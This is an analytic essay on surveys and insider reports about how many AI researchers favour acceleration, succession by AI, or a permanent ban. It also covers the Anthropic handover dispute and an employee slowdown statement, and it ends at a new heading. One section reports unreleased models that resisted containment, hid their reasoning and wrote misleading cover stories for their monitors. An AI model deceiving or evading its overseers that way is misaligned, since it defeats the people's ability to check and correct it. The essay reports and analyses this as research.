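| PauseAI | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Knowing how to build them safely, and democratic control |
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
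| The Act's pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| ControlAI's 2024 plan | Superintelligence for 20 years | Institutions that can control it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Frontier AI development everywhere | Techniques and understanding very unlike today's |
| The Act's ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | No condition |
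| Stop AI | AGI | No condition |

All but the last two prohibitions are conditional. Some of the conditions are vague enough that the prohibitions could become permanent in practice. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 70 percent of researchers or 99 percent, and a signer who expects no such consensus to form gives up nothing by agreeing to the condition. People who sincerely support such a condition should be able to describe an experiment or proof that would count towards meeting it.

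The Act's ban is unconditional, but Sanders, its sponsor, gives conditional reasons for it. He wants to forbid systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which would be no reason to forbid one that people could control. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a December speech he allowed that experts' fears might be "misplaced" and said he "would rather be safe than sorry." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of endorsing a permanent one. Congress could in any case repeal a permanent law whenever it had the votes.

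Stop AI's position comes closest to a sacred value. Its first two reasons, extinction and unemployment, are about consequences, but its use of "always" implies that no discovery could make it acceptable for machines to take over the thinking. Members may weigh these reasons differently, and one who joined out of fear of extinction might leave if that danger passed.

Little is known about how these campaigners would respond to being offered money. Some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, which suggests that a modest sum would not move them, but people can go on hunger strike over an instrumental red line as well as a sacred value. Their anger is also hard to interpret. Sanders attacks "Big Tech oligarchs", but he has attacked rich people for decades, and much of his anger seems to be about who controls AI and who profits from it.

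### What the public wants

CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

Later that month, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The 64 percent must include some people who would like AI to stop altogether, because the question did not offer that answer, but they should not all be counted as supporters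 of a ban, or even of a pause.

About 8 in 10 voters wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as highly important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This suggests that voters care less about the race with China, which Trump gives as a reason not to slow down, than about human control. The result also fits the safety argument better than it fits objections to even a safe superintelligence, though someone worried about self-rule would want human control too.

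Stop AI claims to exercise "the will of the people", citing a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. The question did not cover whether a ban should be permanent or include everything Stop AI calls AGI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by the Associated Press, regularly used AI to write her assignments and tests, but she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation and worried about what AI would do to children.

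## What surveys of AI researchers show about how common these views are

Most voters can influence AI only through their governments, while far fewer people directly decide what AI companies build. If many of these decision-makers hold non-negotiable views, a compromise that the public likes may still fail. No published survey appears to cover whether AI researchers or executives think AI should replace humanity, hope to become posthuman, or support effective accelerationism. Existing surveys mostly cover how fast AI should develop, what could go wrong, and when AGI will arrive. A few of the answers give a rough upper limit on how common non-negotiable views can be.

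### Who counts as an AI insider

An AI insider is someone whose job, money or office gives them direct influence over the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Insiders include a chief executive who approves a training run, the senior engineers who design it, an investor who could refuse to fund it and an official who could forbid it. A professor who trains a model to read X-rays usually isn't an insider.

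Researchers tend to survey people who have published scientific papers, because their names and email addresses are easy to find. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such surveys. The team, at University College London, wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a free online archive, and analysed 4,260 replies. Of those who replied, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

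Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the researchers it surveyed as "closest to the technology and most influential in steering its development". The claim about their influence is doubtful. The sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool in other fields, and about one respondent in twenty said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all. Academics do have some influence, since they invent methods that companies adopt and teach the students whom companies hire, but they can't decide whether a company like OpenAI trains a larger model next year.

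A survey also counts everyone's answer equally, although some people have far more influence over AI than others. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 researchers want machines to replace humanity, and so does one of the five chief executives whose companies lead the field. A survey of all 10,005 people would put the share of these successionists at 2 percent, which sounds negligible even though one of them runs a leading AI company.

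Nobody seems to have published a survey of a random sample of employees at the leading companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one that would ask researchers there under what circumstances they would act on their safety concerns. *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, gathered signatures from 1,171 employees in July 2026, but the signers chose to sign, so they are not a random sample of their colleagues.

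A 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, came closer to reaching people with power. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a third of respondents had experience in the Executive Office of the President and 17 percent in Congress. Many had presumably left those jobs, and few would have had any say over what AI a company trains.

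### How fast researchers want AI to develop

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They approached everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Field (2025) describes a much smaller survey, mainly of authors from one of those venues, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* All three surveys of authors included a question about speed or timing.

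| Survey | When | Replies analysed | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15 percent | Which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | Much slower 5 percent, somewhat slower 30, current speed 27, somewhat faster 23, much faster 16 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3 percent | Should people develop AI as quickly as possible? | Yes 29 percent, no about 40 |
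| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | About 10 percent | When should we build AGI? | Most safety researchers said "eventually, but not soon"; industry was divided |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it, but the 4,260 replies they analysed came from 4.3 percent of the people they invited. AI Impacts uses the lower figure in its *FAQ* to argue that its own methods are better. It paid participants and sent vague invitations that did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to take part.

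Researchers were divided in 2023, with 35 percent preferring slower progress and 38 percent preferring faster. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) reported that the UCL respondents leaned against moving quickly in 2024. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

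The 2023 and 2026 surveys put different questions to different people, so comparing them does not establish that opinion has moved sharply towards caution. It may have, given how much more capable and troublesome AI systems became over those three years. But someone who wants frontier AI to slow down and medical AI to speed up might have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023 and "slow" in 2026 without changing their mind. Only AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in several years, and it does not seem to have published the results of its 2024 round.

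"Slowing or stopping" also covers a wide range of opinion. That majority includes both an engineer who wants three more months for safety tests and a member of Stop AI who wants a permanent ban. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 people on an online forum gave their strongest support to an immediate pause, provided the whole world joined in, and strongly opposed never building AGI. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it shows that people can want to stop now without wanting to stop forever.

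The UCL question gives a rough upper limit on how many respondents were accelerationists. Anyone who thinks slowing AI is a moral crime would presumably agree that people should develop it as quickly as possible, so at most 29 percent of respondents could have held that view. The true share is probably much lower, because many people must have agreed for ordinary reasons, such as wanting new medicines soon. Some may have taken "possible" to mean "possible without undue danger".

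O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey that sets a similar limit on how many researchers put AGI above everything else. It covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Asked to choose, 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Those who chose AGI were not necessarily unwilling to compromise on it, but anyone who was unwilling would presumably have been among the 23 percent.

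No comparable ceiling exists for successionism, because successionists can favour any speed.

### Researchers who would never build AGI

Field's survey included the answer option most relevant to absolutist opposition, "We should never build AGI." The other options were to build it eventually but not soon, to build it soon but not as fast as possible, and to develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than most definitions set.

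People who chose "never" tended to disagree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.8, compared with 3.4 for people who wanted AGI soon. More generally, Field found that people's preferred date for AGI was closely related to how serious they thought the risks were. This suggests that many of them, like Owen, were reasoning about the danger.

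But people's values can also shape what they believe about the facts. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a mind greater than ours has a motive to believe that nobody could switch it off. To find out whether the value or the belief came first, Field would have had to ask the "never" group whether they would still object if the off switch worked.

Field tested whether a short passage could change people's minds. Each participant read one of four and then rated the same statements about AI again. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, whichever passage people read, and Field suggested that participants might have been defensive. This is weak evidence of rigidity, because 87 people divided among four passages is only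 about 22 each, too few to detect a modest change. Experts may also have seen the arguments before, or might need more than a short excerpt to reconsider a long-held view.

The comparisons between professions rest on even fewer people. The published percentages for academics, industry staff and safety researchers are consistent with 86 people having answered the question about their work, 14 of them in industry. If 36 percent of the industry group preferred rapid development, as Field seems to report, that would be five people. With a sample this small, the true share in industry could plausibly be from 16 to 61 percent.

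In Field's survey, 57 percent of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. This is one premise of the welfare argument for succession, but people can agree with it and conclude only that nobody should be cruel to machines.

### Why forecasts do not measure approval

Surveys of AI researchers are best known for their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that, if AI progresses rapidly before 2030, it will cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive.

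An estimate like this does not show whether the person would regret the outcome. Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent it, and Sutton, who tells people not to resist it, could give the same number. Someone who wanted AI to replace us but thought it would never be capable of doing so might give a much lower one.

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival put a similar question to their invitees, who included leaders in AI safety. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. This group was far from typical of AI researchers. One critic thought the invited circle accounted for perhaps 30 percent of thinking about such risks, and that attendees had read memos arguing for some of the priorities they then endorsed.

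Some respondents' comments are more useful here than the median estimate. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans like us left alive. Another excluded a future in which people deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many of their values. Both were explaining how they understood the question, and neither said they wanted such a future. But a successionist who defined disempowerment this way would exclude the outcome they hoped for, and could give a low estimate of the risk while expecting machines to replace humans.

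Questions about worry have a similar limitation. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by topic. About 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. They took this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. The answers are good evidence of what worried respondents most in 2024, but someone could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Neither people who would welcome being replaced by machines nor people who found the idea ridiculous would name it as a worry.

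Only 1 percent of the answers concerned a slowdown in AI progress, which is what a committed accelerationist should fear most. Some of these came from people who thought research might stall by itself, rather than from fear of regulators.

The UCL team also asked whether AGI is inevitable. Just over half agreed, and about a quarter disagreed. The evolutionary argument for succession relies on a similar premise. Researchers who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name extinction or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed).

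Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every job. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A question about "replacing humanity" might therefore get far less support than one about "our digital descendants", even though a successionist could use either phrase for the same future.

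### How precisely a survey could measure a rare view

Suppose that Field had asked all 111 respondents whether AI should replace humanity, and that six had said yes. That is 5.4 percent of the sample, but the share among all the researchers whom the sample represents could easily be higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the likely range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

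Here p is the share in the sample (0.054), n is the number of respondents (111), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The first part, p + z²/2n, is 0.071, the part after the ± sign is 0.045, and the divisor is 1.035. The interval therefore runs from about 2.5 to 11 percent. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share.

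If the same share had said yes in a larger sample of 4,260 people, the interval would narrow to about 4.8–6.1 percent.

These intervals are reliable only if every researcher was equally likely to reply, which a large sample does not ensure. Field emailed 1,090 people. If only 22 of them (2 percent) were successionists, but they were keen to discuss the future of AI and six replied, along with 105 of the others, the survey result would be 5.4 percent and its interval would miss the true figure. The result would also be 5.4 percent if 109 of them (10 percent) were successionists, but most kept quiet and again only six replied, along with 105 of the others.

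Some people decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2023, AI Impacts approached roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told *Scientific American*, in the article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that he had read the questions and declined because many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction.

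AI Impacts has good evidence that worried respondents did not inflate its median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar. The median was 5 percent both overall and among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and so had little reason to seek out the survey. This defence doesn't extend to measuring how common a rare view is, because a few extra supporters barely move a median but can greatly change the measured share. If successionists were twice as likely as others to take part, the survey would find nearly twice their true share.

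Small samples can also make a view seem absent. If none of Field's 14 industry respondents had endorsed succession, the true share in industry could still have been as high as 19 percent.

### Three questions worth asking

A better survey would separate what people want from what they expect, and then test how firmly they want it. Three questions would cover most of this:

1. Which of these long-run futures would you most like, and which would you never accept? (a) People stay in charge and AIs remain tools. (b) People and AIs share the future as equals. (c) People change themselves until nobody is biologically human. (d) AIs that are separate from us replace humanity. (e) Nobody ever builds AI that surpasses people.
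2. What is the smallest reduction in the risk of human extinction that would justify pausing frontier AI for a year? And how small would that risk have to be before you would accept building a superintelligence? (Both questions offer a range of percentages and the answer "nothing would change my mind".)
3. Suppose a treaty permanently ruled out the future you most want. Would you support it, and how angry would you be with an official who proposed it? (Half of the respondents, chosen at random, also read that governments would spend an extra $100 billion a year on medical research in return.)

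The first question separates transhumanists, who would choose (c), from successionists, who would choose (d). Torres thinks people too often miss this distinction. The question doesn't cover which outcomes are likely or how soon they might happen. Asking what people would never accept matters as much as asking what they want, since someone might prefer that AIs remain tools but still be willing to share the future with them.

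The second question tests whether consequences matter. An accelerationist who opposes delay because people would die in the meantime should be able to name a figure. By the earlier calculation, it should be no more than about 0.7 percentage points if AI would prevent every death. Owen would name a figure too. Ruth would say nothing could change her mind about superintelligence, although she might accept a pause for almost any reason. Anyone who answers "nothing" should also be asked whose evidence they would trust.

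In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of the officials and other security professionals surveyed thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. People who can name such a threshold are weighing American leadership against danger, so it is not a sacred value for them.

The third question uses the design of Ginges and colleagues' peace deals, so the offer of medical research should reduce opposition among people with a strong preference but anger those who hold their chosen future as sacred. The benefit goes to the public because even someone with no sacred values might see a personal payment as a bribe. But medical research also saves lives, so some people may see the treaty as a tragic choice rather than a taboo one. A third version offering only tax cuts would help distinguish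 these two reactions.

The comparison can only be made between groups, because each person sees one version of the treaty. If 5 percent of researchers would never give up their preferred future, a survey would need 2,000 replies to find 100 of them, or 50 for each of two versions. Grace and colleagues had that many respondents, but Field did not.

### People who hide unpopular opinions

Some people would not admit that they would be content for AI to replace humanity, even in a survey that promised confidentiality. An employee might fear that a leaked answer would embarrass the company. Researchers at some safety organisations might be equally reluctant to say that AI should develop as fast as possible.

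A list experiment lets people reveal such an opinion without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads four ordinary statements, such as "AI companies should pay artists whose work they use" and "I would let an AI drive my children to school". The other group reads the same four statements plus a fifth, "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

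If the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 1.98, the difference of 0.08 must come from the extra statement, apart from chance. The researchers can estimate that 8 percent agree with it, but they can't tell who, because someone who answers "two" might have agreed with any two of the five. Anyone who agrees with all five reveals their view of the extra statement, so the researchers should choose ordinary statements that hardly anyone would accept together.

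This secrecy makes the estimate much less precise, because people's opinions on the other four statements add noise. If the number of statements that people accept has a standard deviation of about 1 in each group, and the groups are equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 3.92 ÷ √n, where n is the total number of respondents. With 4,260 respondents, the margin is 6 percentage points, so an estimate of 8 percent would have a range of 2 to 14 percent. With 111 respondents, it is 37 points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 2 points would take more than 38,000 replies, several times the combined total from all the surveys of AI authors described here.

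Using ordinary statements that people mostly agree on would reduce the noise. Halving the standard deviation would halve the margin of error, to 3 percentage points with 4,260 respondents. That would still be too imprecise to distinguish 2 percent from 4 percent, but it could reveal large-scale concealment. For example, if 3 percent endorsed succession when asked openly and the list experiment gave 15 percent, many people would almost certainly be hiding their views.

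None of these methods would work for the few dozen executives and investors with the most power over AI. There are too few of them for a list experiment, and a promise of anonymity means little to people readers could identify from their jobs.

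## What insiders report and what employees sign

Most of what outsiders know about the hopes of AI executives and senior engineers comes from conversations that colleagues recall or journalists report anonymously. Employees also occasionally sign open letters. These sources include people the surveys missed, but nobody drew a sample, so any percentage based on them is one well-placed person's guess.

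### Andrew Critch's estimates

The best-known guesses come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimated that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction for moral reasons, because they think AI will be better than us and the universe will improve if it replaces us. He thought about 5 percent accept extinction for evolutionary reasons, because they think AI will be fitter and nearly every species dies out eventually. AI Frontiers quoted him in September 2026 to support its claim that utilitarian sympathy for AI successors is more common in the field than evolutionary sympathy.

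In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) wrote that he had met "a surprising number of people" who seemed to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He thought more than 1 percent of AI developers felt this way, and maybe as many as 10 percent. He based this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

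The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The 2024 range covers people who would accept extinction for any reason, and Critch's list of reasons includes selfishness, anger at humanity, love for an AI partner and a feeling that AIs are our children. The later figures cover only two reasons, yet they add up to 15 percent if nobody holds both. Perhaps many people hold both, or after 2024 Critch met more people who would accept extinction, or "AI professionals" is a different group from "AI developers".

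The 2024 range of 1 to 10 percent is wide. If Critch had spoken to 300 people, it would mean anywhere from three to thirty of them, and a tally would have shown which was closer. So he was probably unsure how closely his colleagues resembled the rest of the field, or which remarks to take seriously. Someone who says after a bad week of news that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may not intend to help end it.

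The same post contains a forecast with almost the same numbers, which is easy to mistake for the estimate. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of all humans to tolerate an economy that, after AGI arrives, gradually stops needing or serving people. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would be 82 million to 820 million people. He expects industries that machines depend on, such as mining, construction and freight, to flourish, while industries that serve only people, such as health care and education, wither. He also expects the people who go along with this to gain power until machines replace them too. The forecast is about what people will tolerate, and a person can tolerate such an economy for a good income without wanting humanity to disappear.

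Critch had more reason than most people to notice and remember a successionist, though his memories may be accurate. He put the chance that humanity will not survive AI at about 85 percent, and attributed 50 points of that to this gradual process, which he thinks successionism helps drive. He also co-founded a health care company, partly to strengthen the industries he thinks could prevent it.

### Off the record in San Francisco

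Jasmine Sun, a journalist, interviews researchers at the leading AI companies, both friends and strangers, for about an hour each, off the record. She also goes to the industry's parties and conferences. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a man at a workshop who complained that everyone there was worrying about what would happen to humans after AGI. He was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another man, whom Sun called very influential, told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

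Sun doesn't think this view is common in the AI companies. She calls such views "successionist-lite", because they range from indifference about who is in charge to a preference for AIs. They need not involve human extinction. The man at the workshop could be delighted to see AIs run every government and still want people to live comfortably under them.

Teslo had a similar impression in November 2026. She wrote that successionism did not seem popular or common, although she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She found it far more common to think that people should survive but let an AI direct their future. According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports such a handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. She published her essay after three weeks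 of living in San Francisco. The AI safety community also includes many people at universities and nonprofits who have no say in what the companies build.

Some supporters of a handover set a condition. According to Teslo, the blogger Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that it was. If nobody can, Alexander's condition rules out a handover, much as Faggella's demand for consciousness does.

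### Expecting AI rule and welcoming it

The lab employee Teslo met expected an AI to rule people permanently but wished for something else. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this combination is typical of the industry. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said that he despised this consensus and that people share it because they think the replacement is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. OpenAI later published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

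People can combine expecting AI rule and approving of it in four ways.

| | Thinks AI rule is inevitable | Thinks people could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of it | Richard Sutton | The man who worried about "monkeys" |
| Would prefer something else | Teslo's lab employee | Dean Ball |

The man at Sun's workshop belongs in the right-hand column because he feared that people would stay in charge, a fear that makes no sense if AI rule is certain.

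If China and the United States agreed to a halt and inspectors showed that they could enforce it, Teslo's employee would lose his reason to feel resigned and might well support the agreement, while the man at the workshop would have even more to worry about. Until something like that happens, both can go on building the same systems, and a colleague who saw only their work could not tell them apart.

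Ball argues against inevitability on the grounds that people who believed in it five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment. This shows they misjudged the speed of the change, though they may still be right about where it leads. Ball admitted that he could be wrong too, for instance if companies run by AI began to outcompete companies run by people.

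### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote that a consensus had developed "among some employees" at Anthropic that people will safely cede power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. "Some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand, and because the report combines "will" with "should", it is unclear how many of them like the idea.

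Mills also reviewed past statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he told the New York Times that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An old product slide, made public in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is alarming, but a slide is poor evidence of what a company believes, and whoever wrote it may have been joking.

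An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Leaders at two rival companies had meanwhile publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

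Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposed handing governance over to AI but thought that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

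He also wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. People talk this way about taboo trade-offs, in this case between self-government and more ordinary goods. Taken literally, it means no improvement in safety could give an AI the right to govern.

It is hard to decide what counts as governing. An AI that sets each citizen's income is surely governing, unlike a car that brakes for a child, and Amodei's 2024 essay had raised the possibility of such an AI. He did not necessarily contradict himself, because he had offered it as one of several options and suggested that the AI's judgements might derive from human values. Still, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams doesn't believe the denial and argues that other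 leaders at Anthropic have supported a handover much more explicitly.

All three executives had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its share price was falling. Meta and OpenAI compete with it. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a backlash against the industry. The three executives' statements are good evidence of what an AI executive thinks the public wants to hear, but much weaker evidence of what they would refuse to do.

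### Employees who think their own models are unsafe

A day before the story about handing over authority, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems. Others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

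An employee who expects a solution has no reason to say "ever", as the headline did when it called the models "too powerful to ever release". Even the pessimists, as Mills describes them, object to the danger. One researcher told her that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would defeat many of the current safeguards. A reliable way to catch deceptive models would answer that objection, so this is Owen's kind of refusal.

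OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Some of the employees wanted the strongest models reserved for use inside the companies, which is the arrangement Anthropic was warning about.

The two Axios stories may describe some of the same people. An engineer can believe that humanity should one day hand authority to an AI that has proved safe, and also believe that the one their company is building is nowhere near safe enough.

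### *Pacing the Frontier*

As of July 2026, 1,171 employees had signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

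The signers are asking for the means to slow down, and they leave open when anyone should use them. News coverage blurred this distinction, as in the headline of CNN's report, which appeared on ABC11 as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and went further than the signers' statement.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Their colleagues' comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted American support for the effort partly to protect the liberties of the free world. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

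The statement describes its 1,171 signers as employees of "frontier AI companies", but nobody has established how many people were in a position to sign, so the percentage who did is unknown. It would be 23 percent if 5,000 people could have signed and about 6 percent if 20,000 could have. Counting everyone who works at Google would lower it to around 1 percent or less, although most of Google's employees have nothing to do with frontier models.

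Agreeing on the number of eligible employees would not settle the matter either, because people have many reasons for not signing. Some never saw the statement, some thought it too weak, and some may have worried about how their managers would react. At Anthropic, employees could instead have felt pressure to sign, since the chief executive had signed and the company told CNN it was glad to see such broad agreement.

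The count is more useful as a minimum. Someone who thinks any slowing of AI is a moral crime would be unlikely to ask a government for the tools to slow it. So at least 1,171 employees, including several of the most senior scientists in the industry, are probably not accelerationists of that kind. The statement is much weaker evidence about successionism, because someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity could want extra time to get it right.

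### What people hide and what they exaggerate

Michael Druggan worked at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. According to AI Frontiers, he expressed accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". This is a single case, and the reason for his departure is his own account. But colleagues who agreed with him would have had good reason to stop posting about their views.

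Fear of AI is much safer to express. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and he still runs Anthropic. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. For an employee, saying that it would be fine if AI killed everyone is apparently riskier, so public statements will tend to make successionism look rarer than it is.

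Sun's promise not to name people removes some of that pressure, but off-the-record talk can be distorted in other ways. She says that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people there admire founders who announce plans to automate all human labour. Someone who calls humans monkeys in that setting might be partly boasting.

The people who talk to Sun, Teslo and Critch are also unusual, since those most eager to discuss the future of AI are the most likely to turn up. For example, a workshop on life after AGI might attract 20 percent of a company's successionists but only 2 percent of their colleagues. If successionists made up 2 percent of the company, they would make up 17 percent of its employees at the workshop.

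Several such reports don't necessarily corroborate one another, either, because Sun, Teslo and Critch could all have spoken to the same person. Sun and Teslo both move in San Francisco's AI circles, and Critch works in nearby Berkeley. Since Sun and Teslo protect their sources, nobody else can check.

Teslo's reported impression is that support for a handover is higher inside the companies. This fits Kulveit's hypothesis about AI builders in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. But Teslo was describing a handover, which leaves people alive, and many people in the AI safety community are too close to the companies to serve as a comparison group.

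### How a few senior believers could matter

Sun thinks the beliefs of a handful of people are "load-bearing" because so few have the technical ability to build frontier AI. As a rough illustration, suppose five companies can build a superintelligence and each picks its leader at random from AI professionals. If 1 percent of professionals would accept human extinction, the chance that at least one of the five leaders would is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. If 10 percent would, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent.

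Companies don't choose leaders at random. Boards might avoid people with such views, or those people might be more ambitious and so more likely to become leaders. Even one such leader could be enough to matter.

Critch also warns that alignment may not keep people safe, as researchers usually hope it will, because a perfectly obedient AI does what its owner wants, and an owner who doesn't mind human extinction could use it in ways that cause it. He adds that successionists with quite different motives could cooperate without ever discussing them. For example, someone who resents humanity and someone who regards AIs as their children could work together on the next training run without agreeing on anything else.

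A leader with such plans would still need engineers, money, chips and a government that left the company alone. Most of those engineers presumably want their families to live, and they can refuse the work, resign, or call a reporter, as some of Mills's sources apparently did. This offers less protection if the company needs fewer engineers, and AI is already doing a growing share of their work. By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times.

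## What people and companies did when their commitments became costly

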